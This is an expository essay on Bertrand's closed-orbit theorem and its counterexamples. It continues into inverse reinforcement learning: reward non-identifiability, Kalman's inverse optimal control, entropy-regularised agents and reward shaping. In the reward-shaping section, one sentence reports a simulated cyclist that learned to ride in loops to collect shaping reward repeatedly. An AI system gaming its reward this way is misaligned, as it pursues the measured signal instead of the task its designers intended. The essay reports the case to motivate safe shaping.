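*Plane Curves Whose Curvature Is a Function of the Distance* (2026) gives both values for a constant force (ν = 1). The angle is 180°/√3 for nearly circular orbits, which is the 103.9° that Newton calculated, and it approaches 90° at high energy.

For ν between −2 and 0, a body with enough energy does escape. If we set the potential to zero at infinity, bound orbits have negative energy, and the longest have an energy just below zero. So put E = 0 and U = −Ku^(−ν), with K a positive constant:

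(du/dθ)² + u² = (2K/h²)u^(−ν).

Dividing by u^(−ν) and writing x for u^((2+ν)/2) turns this into

(2/(2 + ν))² (dx/dθ)² + x² = 2K/h².

This is the energy equation of a weight on a spring, with angle in place of time. From the nearest point to infinity, x falls from its largest value to zero, a quarter of a cycle. A quarter-cycle would take 90° if the factor in front were 1, and here it takes 2/(2 + ν) times as much. The apsidal angle therefore tends to 180°/(2 + ν). This equals 180°/√(2 + ν) only if 2 + ν = 1, which gives ν = −1, the inverse-square force.

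All the potentials in this table have a rational near-circular angle, but only two keep the same angle for the longest orbits.

| Exponent ν of the potential | Force varies as | Angle near a circle | Limit for the longest orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −14/9 | r^(−23/9) | 270° | 405° |
| −1 | r^(−2) | 180° | 180° |
| 1/4 | r^(−3/4) | 120° | 90° |
| 2 | r | 90° | 90° |
| 7 | r⁶ | 60° | 90° |
| 14 | r¹³ | 45° | 90° |

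### A force that closes only the smallest oscillations

The case ν = 7, where the force grows as the sixth power of the distance, shows why the third step is necessary. A body slightly disturbed from a circular orbit moves in and out three times per turn, so its orbit appears to close. *Closed, spirograph-like orbits in power law central potentials* tests whether it does by computing the paths of bodies that start in a circular orbit and are suddenly pushed outward.

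When the push gave the body an outward speed of 0.3 per cent of its orbital speed, its distance from the centre varied by about 0.1 per cent and returned to its starting value after one turn. A push a hundred times stronger made the distance vary by about 10 per cent. The distance then oscillated only 2.95 times per turn, giving an apsidal angle of 61 degrees, and after one turn the body was about 3 per cent closer to the centre than when it started.

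Some stronger pushes produce closed orbits again. With an outward speed of about 1.37 times the orbital speed, the body traces a five-pointed star and closes after two turns, at an apsidal angle of 72 degrees. Rojas (2017), in *The monotonicity of the apsidal angle using the theory of potential oscillators*, proved that for ν above 2 the angle increases with energy at any fixed angular momentum. For ν = 7 it rises from 60 degrees towards 90, taking each value in between exactly once. An orbit closes exactly when its angle is a rational multiple of 180 degrees. There are infinitely many such orbits, but an energy chosen at random has probability zero of giving one, because the rational numbers have measure zero.

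An astronomer who saw only nearly circular orbits under this force could easily conclude that all its orbits close. The astronomer could still distinguish the force from gravity by counting how often the orbiting body moves in and out per turn, which is three times under this force and once under gravity.

### Other ways to prove it

The change from 60 to 61 degrees suggests a different third step, which the physicist L. S. Brown published in 1978. Let a be the amount by which the distance rises and falls, as a fraction of the circle's radius. For small a, the square of the number of oscillations per turn is about

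(ν + 2)[1 − (ν − 2)(ν + 1)a²/12].

The correction is zero only for ν = 2 and ν = −1. For any other power, the angle changes once the orbit departs noticeably from a circle.

Brown preferred this perturbative method, which works outwards from small disturbances, because it considers only orbits of finite size, whereas Bertrand let one turning point go to infinity. Chin answers with the mathematician Vladimir Arnold's argument that if the angle is the same at every energy, we can calculate it at any convenient energy, including in a limit. That seems a sufficient defence of Bertrand's proof. But the perturbative method gives a stronger theorem, because it needs fewer orbits. Féjoz and Kaczmarek (2004), in *Sur le théorème de Bertrand*, use it to show that if all the orbits sufficiently near one circular orbit close, the force must follow one of the two laws at distances around that radius.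 This does not conflict with the ν = 7 example, whose nearly circular orbits close only approximately. Grandati and colleagues instead treat the third step as an inverse problem. They regard u as the position of a body oscillating in a well, with θ as time. Knowing that the oscillation takes equally long at every energy fixes the width of the well at each height but not its shape. The second step has already restricted the potential to powers, so matching the width at a single height determines ν.

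Bertrand opened his paper by calling closed orbits the main cause of the solar system's stability. Later work gives reason to doubt this. *Exponential stability in the perturbed central force problem* (Bambusi, Fusè and Sansottera, 2017) proves that for a wide class of smooth potentials, a small disturbance leaves a body's energy and angular momentum nearly unchanged for an extremely long time. The proof leaves out two exceptions, the potentials that close every orbit. On a closed orbit, a body meets the same small push at the same place on every turn, so the effects can add up, while on a rosette they tend to average out. Féjoz and Kaczmarek remark that this property of Newton's force makes disturbances between planets hard to study.

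The theorem came surprisingly late, in 1873. Newton already knew the apsidal angle of near-circular orbits for every power-law force and had shown that both force laws the theorem allows produce ellipses. Jean Sivardière, quoted in *Why Cassini's Oval Could Not Replace Kepler's Ellipse?*, thought the theorem "could have easily been discovered by Newton". Probably no one had asked which forces close every orbit before Bertrand. *Darboux inversions of the Kepler problem* (2022) credits him with posing the question as well as answering it.

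In 1877, Bertrand went on to ask which forces make every orbit a conic section, this time without assuming that the force was central. He soon proved that it had to be central. *Projective dynamics and classical gravitation* describes how Gaston Darboux and Georges Halphen then found the possible forces, but suggests that no one has solved the problem completely.

### Two laws and an unknown strength

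Closure leaves the constant k undetermined. If we make either force four times as strong and start the body at twice the speed, it follows the same path in half the time. An observer who times the orbit can calculate k, which is 4π²/T² for the linear force and 4π²a³/T² for the inverse-square force. Here T is the period and a is now half the long axis of the ellipse.

The observer also has to choose between the two laws. Bertrand's requirement that the attraction vanish at infinity leaves only the inverse-square force. This requirement narrows the class of allowed forces but uses no further information about the orbits. Chin justifies a similar restriction by arguing that a linear force could not physically extend over astronomical distances.

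Over shorter distances, though, linear attraction occurs in nature. *On the perturbed harmonic oscillator and celestial mechanics* (2025) gives the example of a star inside a cluster of nearly uniform density. Only the matter closer to the center than the star exerts a net pull on it. The mass of that matter grows as r³, where r is the star's distance from the center, and gravity weakens as 1/r², so the pull grows roughly in proportion to r. An observer of such a star could not assume that the force weakens with distance.

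One non-circular orbit is enough to tell an inverse-square force from a linear one if the observer can see whether the force centre is at a focus of the ellipse (inverse-square) or in the middle (linear). The observer can also count the nearest and farthest points, because the body passes one of each per turn under an inverse-square force and two of each under a linear one. Bertrand described this as a difference between one axis of symmetry through the force centre and two.

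Both tests fail for a circular orbit, because every point is equally far from the centre and the focus is at the centre. The observer then needs to compare the periods of two circular orbits of different sizes around the same centre. The larger orbit takes longer under an inverse-square force, by Kepler's third law, while both take the same time under a linear force.

### Chebyshev and the double stars

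Bertrand ended his paper with a suggestion from the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev that astronomers might use the theorem to extend Newton's law to double stars, pairs of stars that orbit each other. Chebyshev thought the theory of the planets was already good enough without it.

Astronomers had long wondered whether gravitation worked the same way outside the solar system. In 1858 the historian of science William Whewell wrote that the "severe and decisive test" would be to compare the predicted and observed motions of double stars for more than one revolution, and that astronomers were still awaiting the result. John Herschel had calculated that Gamma Virginis, which Whewell describes as the most closely watched pair, took 182 years to complete one revolution.

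A closed orbit looks closed from any angle, which is useful because astronomers see the path of one star around another flattened onto the sky, often at an unknown tilt. The centre of the true ellipse also appears at the centre of the flattened one, but a focus generally doesn't appear at a focus. So if a star traces an ellipse around a companion that is visibly off-centre, and the force is central, we can rule out the linear law.

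However, each pair supplies only one orbit, and the theorem requires every orbit near a circle to close. To apply it, astronomers would have to assume that all double stars obey the same law apart from its strength, much as Newton assumed that the Sun pulls all the planets by the same law. Even then, they would have a limited number of orbits, each known to close only within measurement error.

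## What happens with fewer orbits or a wider class of forces

Bertrand's theorem assumes that every orbit starting near a circle closes, which observations of a handful of double stars can't establish. It also assumes that the force points at a fixed centre, has a strength that depends only on distance, and acts in flat space. Dropping any one of these assumptions allows other forces that meet the same closure condition. The conclusion that only two laws are possible therefore holds only within a particular class of forces.

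### Every energy, but one angular momentum

Suppose an observer sees bodies of every energy that all have the same angular momentum. Take the potential, per unit of mass,

U(r) = −k/r + β/r²,

with k and β positive. This is gravity with an inverse-cube repulsion added, so the pull is g(r) = k/r² − 2β/r³. Binet's equation becomes

d²u/dθ² + (1 + 2β/h²)u = k/h².

This describes a weight on a spring, however large the oscillation, which gives

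apsidal angle = 180°/√(1 + 2β/h²).

(For a body of mass m with full angular momentum L and coefficient β in its full potential energy, the fraction is 2mβ/L².) The angle does not depend on the energy, so with β = 1.5, every bound orbit with h = 1 has an angle of 90 degrees and closes. An observer who saw only these orbits would count two nearest points per turn and, trusting Bertrand's theorem, conclude that the force was proportional to distance. With h = 2, the angle is about 136.1 degrees, and only the circular orbit closes because √1.75 is irrational.

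Physicists call a potential isochrone if the time a body takes to go in and out does not depend on its angular momentum. Ramond and Perez (2021), in *New Methods of Isochrone Mechanics*, use an equivalent condition, that the apsidal angle does not depend on energy. The astronomer Michel Hénon introduced these potentials in the 1950s, when he was looking for one that would act like a spring in the core of a galaxy and like Newtonian gravity in its outskirts. He found

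U(r) = −μ/(b + √(b² + r²)),

where μ sets the strength and b the size of the core. Its apsidal angle is 90° × (1 + h/√(h² + 4μb)), which rises from 90 degrees for small h towards 180 for large h. At h² = 4μb/3 the angle is 135 degrees, and orbits of every energy close.

Ramond and Perez sort the isochrone potentials into four families. A potential is isochrone exactly when a graph of 2r²U against 2r² is an upward-curving arc of a parabola. Adding any multiple of 1/r² to an isochrone potential gives another one, so −k/r + β/r² is isochrone too. Bertrand's two laws are the only isochrone potentials whose apsidal angle is also the same at every angular momentum.

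### Every angular momentum, but one energy

Now suppose that the observer sees every angular momentum but only one energy. Consider the potentials

U(r) = −w/(r²[(r/R)^κ + (R/r)^κ]²),

with w, R and κ positive. Under gravity, a body with zero energy can just escape. Here it can't if it has any angular momentum, because its motion around the centre takes an energy of h²/(2r²), and far out the potential is too weak to supply that much.

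To find the apsidal angle, write S for (r/R)^κ − (R/r)^κ, which grows steadily with r. At zero energy, conservation of energy reduces to

(1/κ²)(dS/dθ)² + S² = 2w/h² − 4.

This is again a spring, and S goes from its lowest value to its highest in 180°/κ, whatever the angular momentum. So if κ is a rational number, k₁/k₂ in lowest terms, all the zero-energy orbits close after k₂ turns. *Supersymmetry of Demkov-Ostrovsky effective potentials in the R_0=0 sector* (Rosu, Reyes and colleagues, 1995) credits this result to the physicists Yuri Demkov and Valentin Ostrovsky. Every positive rational κ gives a different potential. Physicists have used the κ = 1/2 potential to explain the order in which electrons fill atomic shells.

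The case κ = 1 corresponds to the "fish-eye", an idealised lens named after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Olshanii (2022), in *A Novel Potential Featuring Off-Center Circular Orbits*, reached the same potential from Newton's Proposition VII. Newton had worked out the force that keeps a body on a circle when the force centre is inside the circle but not at its middle. His formula uses the body's distance r from the force centre and the length of the chord through both. The force centre splits that chord into two pieces, r and r′. By a theorem of elementary geometry, the product rr′ is the same for every chord through the point. Calling the product R² turns the chord's length into r + R²/r, and Newton's force into a function of r alone:

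g(r) = 4αr/(r² + R²)³, with U(r) = −α/(r² + R²)².

Under this force every zero-energy orbit is a circle that crosses the circle of radius R about the force centre at two opposite points. Orbits at other energies behave differently. Newton's rule for nearly circular orbits gives 180 degrees for the circle of radius R, which has zero energy, but about 108 degrees for a circle of radius R/2. Olshanii also found a quantity that fixes the direction in which each zero-energy orbit is displaced, and that stays constant only when the energy is exactly zero.

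### Forces that depend on direction

So far the force has depended only on distance. Suppose instead that it still points at the centre but has a strength of f(θ)/r², which varies with direction. Equal areas still hold, and Binet's equation becomes

d²u/dθ² + u = f(θ)/h².

The left-hand side acts like a swing that takes one full turn to go back and forth, and f acts like someone pushing it. Only a push that repeats once per turn, in the form of cos θ or sin θ, builds up from one turn to the next. If f has no such component, every bound orbit that avoids the centre closes after a single turn. For example, f(θ) = k(1 + ½ cos 2θ) gives

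u = (k/h²)(1 − ⅙ cos 2θ) + A cos(θ − θ₀),

which has the same value at θ + 360° as at θ. *Darboux inversions of the Kepler problem* traces examples of this kind to the mathematician Carl Jacobi, through a note Darboux published in 1884. They show how much Bertrand's theorem owes to the assumption that strength depends only on distance. Without it, even an observer who knows that the force points at the centre and falls as 1/r² has an almost arbitrary function f left to find.

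The force need not point at the centre either. Attach a body to two springs at right angles, so that

d²x/dt² = −ω₁²x and d²y/dt² = −ω₂²y.

Every orbit closes if the ratio of ω₂ to ω₁ is a ratio of whole numbers. If ω₂ is twice ω₁, for example, the body goes up and down twice for each trip from side to side and back. If the ratio is √2, the only orbits that close are those along a single spring. Unless the springs are equally stiff, the force generally does not point at the centre, so an observer who timed the motion could detect that the line from the centre to the body sweeps out unequal areas in equal times.

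A more surprising family appeared in 2009. Tremblay, Turbiner and Winternitz (2009), in *Periodic orbits for an infinite family of classical superintegrable systems*, studied the potential

V(r, φ) = ω²r² + αk²/(r² cos² kφ) + βk²/(r² sin² kφ),

where φ is the direction and α and β are constants. If both are positive, the last two terms become infinite along certain rays, and the body stays inside a wedge 90°/k wide. It moves in and out while it swings from one side of the wedge to the other. The ratio of the two rates depends only on k, so all bounded trajectories close when k is rational. The constants α and β can take any positive values, so a single value of k already gives infinitely many potentials.

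Physicists call such systems superintegrable. A body in a plane has two position and two velocity coordinates, and each independent conserved quantity removes one of these four degrees of freedom. Three conserved quantities leave a single curve, and a body that stays within a finite region must return to its starting point along that curve. *Classical and Quantum Superintegrability with Applications* (2013) uses Bertrand's theorem to show that no other spherically symmetric potential has this property. For the wedge potentials, Gonera (2010) proved in *On the Superintegrability of TTW model* that the third conserved quantity exists exactly when k is rational.

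### Forces that depend on how the body is moving

Newton's rotating ellipse suggests another way around the theorem, which is to let the force depend on the orbit's angular momentum h. The inverse-cube force that rotates an orbit is proportional to h², so a central force that depends only on distance can supply the right amount for only one value of h. A force that also depends on h can give every orbit the same apsidal angle.

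Al-Hashimi (2019), in *Energy and Angular Momentum Dependent Potentials with Closed Orbits*, proves that infinitely many potentials of this sort close their orbits. One of the examples, per unit of mass, is

U = ½(λ² − 1)(h/r − c)²,

where λ and c are constants. Along any one orbit h does not change, and Binet's equation becomes

d²u/dθ² + λ²u = (λ² − 1)c/h.

The apsidal angle is 180°/λ at every energy and angular momentum h, so the orbits close for any rational λ. The relativistic correction to the Sun's pull also depends on h, so such a force isn't necessarily contrived. An observer can't rule it out just because a simpler law also fits the orbits.

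### Curved surfaces and curved spacetimes

Joining the two straight edges of half a paper disc makes a cone. If the force centre is at the tip, a body under an inverse-square pull follows the same curve on the paper as it would on a flat sheet, because rolling the paper does not stretch it. The body still crosses 180 degrees of paper from its nearest point to its farthest, but this is now a full turn around the cone, so the orbits close after two turns. Orbits also close on a cone made from any other rational fraction of a disc.

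On a sphere, the potential −(k/ρ) cot χ replaces −k/r, and a multiple of tan² χ replaces the potential of the linear force. Here ρ is the radius of the sphere and χ is the angle between the body and the force centre, measured from the centre of the sphere. Under both potentials, every bound orbit that avoids the singular points is closed. On a small patch around the force centre, the sphere is almost flat and the potentials reduce to those of Bertrand's two laws.

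In 1877 Darboux asked which surfaces of revolution, and which forces along them, produce closed orbits throughout some range of starting conditions. For smooth enough surfaces and forces he found two families, one with two adjustable constants and the other with three, not counting a rational number that works like the fraction of the disc. The first family is the inverse-square law carried over to surfaces of constant curvature. *Darboux inversions of the Kepler problem* shows that the second comes from the first by a transformation that exchanges the roles of energy and potential and rescales distances on the surface. A related transformation connects Bertrand's two laws in the plane. Squaring every distance from the centre and doubling every angle turns an ellipse traced under the linear force into a planetary ellipse with the force centre at a focus. The Scottish mathematician Colin MacLaurin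 published the general form of this rule in 1742.

On some curved surfaces, every path closes without any force. A body sliding freely on a sphere follows a great circle, and in 1903 Otto Zoll constructed another surface of revolution on which all the free paths close and have the same length.

In general relativity, Volker Perlick classified the spherically symmetric, unchanging spacetimes in which every point lies on a circular orbit and every orbit close enough to a circular one repeats. The spacetime around the Sun is not one of them, because Mercury's perihelion advances. *Bertrand spacetimes as Kepler/oscillator potentials* (2008) describes the classification as three families, each with several adjustable constants, and shows that their potentials are all curved-space versions of Bertrand's two laws, the inverse-square and the linear. An observer who does not know the geometry therefore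 has to determine more than the strength of the force.

### What a list of periods leaves open

Closure is a demanding condition on a whole set of orbits. An observer might instead have a set of measured periods, and no idea of the path. The simplest case is a body of unit mass that slides back and forth in a one-dimensional well V(x) whose lowest value is 0. At energy E it turns round at two points a distance D(E) apart. Its speed at height V is √(2(E − V)), so a round trip takes

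T(E) = √2 ∫₀ᴱ (dD/dV) dV/√(E − V).

The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel showed how to solve equations of this type, and here the solution is

D(E) = (1/(π√2)) ∫₀ᴱ T(V) dV/√(E − V).

If we know the period at every energy, we can calculate the width of the well at every height, but not the positions of its left and right walls. We can slide each horizontal slice of the well sideways without changing any period, as long as the result is still a well.

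In the symmetric well V = x²/2, a body oscillates with period 2π at every energy. The period is the same in a well with V = 2x² on the right and V = (2/9)x² on the left, because the body spends π/2 on the stiff right-hand side and 3π/2 on the soft left-hand side. Infinitely many other wells also have this period at every energy, but only V = x²/2 is symmetric about its lowest point. An observer who assumes symmetry therefore gets a unique answer, which depends on that assumption as well as on the observed periods.

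An observer who knows the apsidal angle at every energy, but at only one angular momentum, faces the same ambiguity. Grandati and colleagues also consider a different set of angles, those of nearly circular orbits at every radius. Call this angle Φ(r). Newton's rule then turns into an equation for the force,

(r/g) dg/dr = (180°/Φ(r))² − 3,

and solving it gives g(r) up to one overall constant. Both observers have a list of angles that depends on a single number, energy in one case and radius in the other. The first observer still has infinitely many potentials to choose from, whereas the second lacks only the strength of the force. Which orbits the observer measures can therefore matter more than how many.

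### When the shape of every orbit is known

In 1877, Bertrand asked which forces make every orbit a conic section. This question uses more information about the orbits than whether they close, and it allows any force that depends on position. *Projective dynamics and classical gravitation* describes the two classes of force that Darboux and Halphen found.

To picture the first class, draw the Sun and its planets' orbits on a rubber sheet, and stretch the sheet to twice its length in the y direction. The ellipses become other ellipses, and the planets still accelerate towards the Sun, but the pull now depends on direction:

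g = kr/(x² + y²/4)^(3/2).

This is one of the direction-dependent forces f(θ)/r² under which every bound orbit is closed. Requiring the orbits to be conics, and not just closed, narrows f from almost any function to a family set by the few numbers that describe the stretch.

The second class comes from the linear force by projection, as when a lamp casts the shadow of a drawing on a tilted screen. The shadow of a conic is also a conic, and the force becomes proportional to r/p³, where p is the body's distance from a fixed line. Halphen noticed that projecting the inverse-square force in the same way produces only forces already in the first class.

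The list may not be complete for motion in a plane. Bertrand shows that the force acts along straight lines and concludes that these lines meet at a point. *Projective dynamics and classical gravitation* points out that the lines could instead all be tangent to the edge of a rounded region, if the force existed only outside it. Halphen's argument works in three dimensions but not in a plane.

### When the observer has one family of curves

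Bertrand's question of 1877 covers every possible launch. In 1880 U. Dainelli asked which forces could move a body along each curve of a single given family, f(x, y) = c. Ramírez and Sadovskaia (2010), in *Cartesian approach for constrained mechanical systems*, set out the answer. The direction of motion at each point is known, so the velocity must be

v = λ(−∂f/∂y, ∂f/∂x)

for some function λ(x, y), and the acceleration follows from it:

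F = ½∇|v|² − λ[∂(λ ∂f/∂x)/∂x + ∂(λ ∂f/∂y)/∂y]∇f.

The function λ, which sets the speed at every point, can be chosen freely. If the curves are circles around one centre, for example, a body can travel round each at any speed v(r) under an inward pull of v²/r. Newton had the same freedom with circular orbits until he used Kepler's third law to determine the speeds.

Requiring the force to have a potential U narrows the choice, but Nikolai Joukovsky showed in 1890 that two arbitrary functions of one variable each remain. In the 1970s Victor Szebehely treated the case in which the energy E on each curve is also known. The part of the force perpendicular to the curve must equal the squared speed divided by the curve's radius of curvature, and conservation of energy gives the squared speed as 2(E − U). Together these conditions give an equation for how U changes along the lines that cross the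 family of curves at right angles, but the value of U at one point on each crossing line remains free.

For circles, the crossing lines are the rays from the centre, and the solution is

U = [Ψ(θ) + 2∫rE(r) dr]/r²,

where Ψ is any function of direction. If every circle has the energy that gravity would give it, E = −k/(2r), this becomes

U = −k/r + Ψ(θ)/r².

With Ψ equal to a constant β, it is the first counterexample in this section. An observer who knows that circular orbits of every size are possible, and knows the energy of each, still can't tell whether there is also an inverse-cube force. Timing one orbit would show whether there is, because the extra force changes the speed.

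Elliptical orbits still leave the force undetermined if they all belong to one family. For conics of a single eccentricity, Ramírez and Sadovskaia derive an infinite series of potentials with adjustable coefficients. If the observer has only one curve, the force could also be a sum of several others. By Bonnet's theorem, if each of several forces can keep a body on a given curve, so can their sum, provided the square of the starting speed equals the sum of the squares of the speeds the separate forces would require. For example, a body could follow an ellipse while inverse-square forces pull it towards each focus and a linear force pulls it towards the centre.

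The middle column of the table lists the laws that fit the observations once the observer gives up the assumption on the left.

| Assumption dropped | Laws that survive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits at every angular momentum | Isochrone potentials, at suitable values of h | −k/r + β/r² with h² = 2β/3 |
| Orbits at every energy | At least one potential for each rational κ | −α/(r² + R²)² at zero energy |
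| Strength depends only on distance | f(θ)/r², with almost any f | f(θ) = k(1 + ½ cos 2θ) |
| Force points at the centre | Infinitely many | Two springs with frequencies in the ratio 2 to 1 |
| Force does not depend on angular momentum | Infinitely many | ½(λ² − 1)(h/r − c)² with λ rational |
| Space is flat | Darboux's two families, Perlick's three | −(k/ρ) cot χ on a sphere |
| Path is known, not just periods | Every well with the same width at each height | 2x² on the right, (2/9)x² on the left |
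| Force is central, but every orbit is a conic | Stretched inverse-square and projected linear forces | A pull proportional to r/p³ |
| Every launch is covered, but one family of curves is known | One force for each choice of speeds | Circles with a pull of v²/r |

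## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

Closure narrowed the possible forces on a planet to two, but an observer can't use it to learn anything about an agent's reward. Suppose that an environment has n states, that each action always has the same result, and that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. Within n steps, the agent must return to a state it has already visited, because there are only n states. It then repeats the same cycle forever, whatever its reward. A planet has infinitely many possible combinations of position and velocity, so it doesn't have to return to an earlier one, and few forces make every bounded orbit close.

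The cycle the agent settles into does carry some information about its reward. A mouse that ends up staying in the pantry probably has a different reward from one that runs back and forth. To give the observer the best chance of identifying the reward, suppose they know the agent's whole policy, even in states it rarely visits, along with the environment and the discount factor.

### Agents that always choose the best action

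The mouse's reward consists of four numbers, which can take any values, but two rooms and two actions allow only four deterministic policies. Infinitely many rewards must therefore share a policy. Cao and colleagues trace two extreme cases to a 1998 paper by Russell. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. A reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other action also fits, but it explains the behaviour only by assuming that the agent wants to do what it does.

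Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards that fit in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let R be the list of rewards. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a the table for an agent that takes action a in every state. In the notation of Amin and Singh, the policy is optimal exactly when

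(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the observed policy. The condition says that the agent could not gain in any state by taking action a once and then going back to its policy.

For example, suppose a corridor lies between the nest and the pantry, and the mouse can stay put or move one room at a time. It always heads for the pantry and stays there. Each step gives a reward of 0 in the nest, x in the corridor and 1 in the pantry, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The pantry has a value of 10, the corridor x + 9 and the nest 0.9(x + 9). The mouse prefers the pantry to the corridor if x is at most 1, and prefers the corridor to the nest if x is at least −9. Any x in between fits the mouse's behaviour, so it might like the corridor almost as much as the pantry, or it might hate the corridor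 and put up with it to reach the food.

Setting the nest to 0 and the pantry to 1 fixed the unit and the background level, which Amin and Singh regard as only a matter of notation. The range of x reflects real uncertainty, which observing the agent in other environments can reduce. But no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, since an agent that is indifferent to everything might do anything. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would have to misclassify some agents that do have preferences.

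### Kalman's problem

Engineers studied this question long before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started with a control law, the rule a controller uses to respond to a system's state, and looked for every performance measure that would make it optimal. He considered linear systems with a single control and costs quadratic in the state and the control.

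Kalman found that some stable control laws are not optimal for any quadratic cost. A stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when its return difference, which measures how strongly feedback suppresses disturbances at a given frequency, has size at least 1 at every frequency. Suppose a quantity x grows at rate x if left alone, and a controller pushes it back at rate kx. Any k above 1 keeps x under control, but if k is below 2, the controller is not optimal for any cost that adds up the squares of x and the push with positive weights. Restricting the cost to be quadratic therefore rules out some stable behaviours, whereas an unrestricted reward can make any behaviour optimal.

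When a law does pass the test, several costs may still fit it. Take a cart of unit mass with position x and velocity v, and let u be the force on it. If the cost is the total over time of x² + v² + u², the best force is −x − √3v. Changing the expression to x² + v² + u² + xv leaves the best force the same, because xv is half the rate at which x² changes. Over a run that ends at rest at x = 0, the added term therefore totals minus half the square of the starting position, whatever the force.

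### Agents that make mistakes at a known rate

An entropy-regularised agent reveals more than a perfect one. Besides reward, it values the entropy of its policy, −Σπ log π, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. A number λ sets how much entropy is worth in units of reward. Let V(s) be the best total the agent can expect from state s, and let Q(s,a) be what it can expect after taking action a there:

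Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′. Maximising the total gives

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ], with V(s) = λ log Σ exp[Q(s,a)/λ],

where the second sum is over actions. For two actions a and b, λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). The observer can therefore see by how much the agent prefers one action, where a perfect agent would show only which one it prefers. This settles the unit of reward, provided the observer knows λ. Otherwise, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes, a larger reward with more noise can produce the same choices.

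To recover the reward, take logarithms of the policy and substitute for Q:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right except V. If we choose any number v(s) for each state and use it in place of V, the formula gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward has the observed policy (Cao and colleagues, Theorem 1).

To check this, suppose that v is the value function for the new reward. Then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and so

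λ log Σ exp[Q(s,a)/λ] = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation for the value function. Nothing else does. If two functions satisfied it, the gap between them at any state could be no more than γ times the largest gap anywhere, since later values count for only γ as much. As γ is less than 1, the largest gap must be zero.

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. That is two out of four for the mouse with two rooms, and 1,000 out of 4,000 for an environment with 1,000 states and four actions. The number of unknowns grows with the number of states, whereas Bertrand's theorem leaves an observer with two possible laws and one unknown strength, however many orbits there are.

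Economists had reached the same conclusion using a different model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In 2002 they studied people who always choose the best option, but whose choices also depend on random influences the economist can't see. If those influences have a suitable distribution, such people behave exactly like entropy-regularised agents. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to continuous states and actions.

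### One policy, three rewards

For the two-room mouse with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, solving the equations with its original reward (the first in the table below) gives values of 8.84 for the nest and 10.34 for the pantry. The mouse crosses from the nest 59 per cent of the time and stays in the pantry 97 per cent of the time.

If we keep the policy and choose a value for the pantry that is 10 lower, the formula gives the second reward in the table. Setting both values to zero gives the third.

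| | Stay in nest | Cross to pantry | Stay in pantry | Cross to nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in that room | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| First reward | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second reward | 0 | 8 | 0 | −11 |
| Third reward | −0.88 | −0.53 | −0.03 | −3.39 |

A mouse with the first reward likes the food and dislikes the walk. A mouse with the second gets nothing from being in the pantry but loves the trip there and hates the trip back. An observer could watch the two mice in these rooms forever without being able to tell them apart.

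The third reward is the logarithm of each probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that this reward always fits when λ = 1. A mouse with this reward would not need to plan, because the future is worth zero wherever it goes. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning in effect assume such a short-sighted agent.

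A method that returns a single answer must choose among these rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule. Such rules are useful for comparing results, but they provide no evidence that the agent has the selected reward rather than another.

### Reward shaping

The second reward is a shaped version of the first. Engineers often add small rewards to help an agent learn a task whose real reward comes late, and this can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of added reward that avoids such failures. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

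γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes, so the terms for the states in between cancel. If the path never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it started, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment.

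With Φ = 0 in the nest and Φ = 10 in the pantry, shaping turns the first reward into the second. It adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for going to the pantry, subtracts 10 from the reward for going back, and subtracts 10 − 9 = 1 from the reward for each step in the pantry. More generally, any two rewards that fit the same entropy-regularised policy in one environment differ by a shaping term averaged over the possible next states.

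Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If we know nothing about the environment, shaping is the only addition certain to preserve the optimal policies. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed that this remains true when we have some knowledge of the environment, for instance that the agent is on a grid and can't jump between distant squares. The result holds as long as, wherever two moves are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them.

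Adding a reward that depends only on the state is not always shaping, as *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) notes. If we add 5 to both actions in the nest under the first reward, an optimal mouse will stay there for ever, because staying is now worth 50. Adding the same constant c everywhere does not change which behaviour is optimal if the agent cannot affect how long an episode lasts, since it amounts to shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ). *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that even a constant matters if the agent can affect the length. A bonus for every step then gives the agent a reason to delay the end of the episode.

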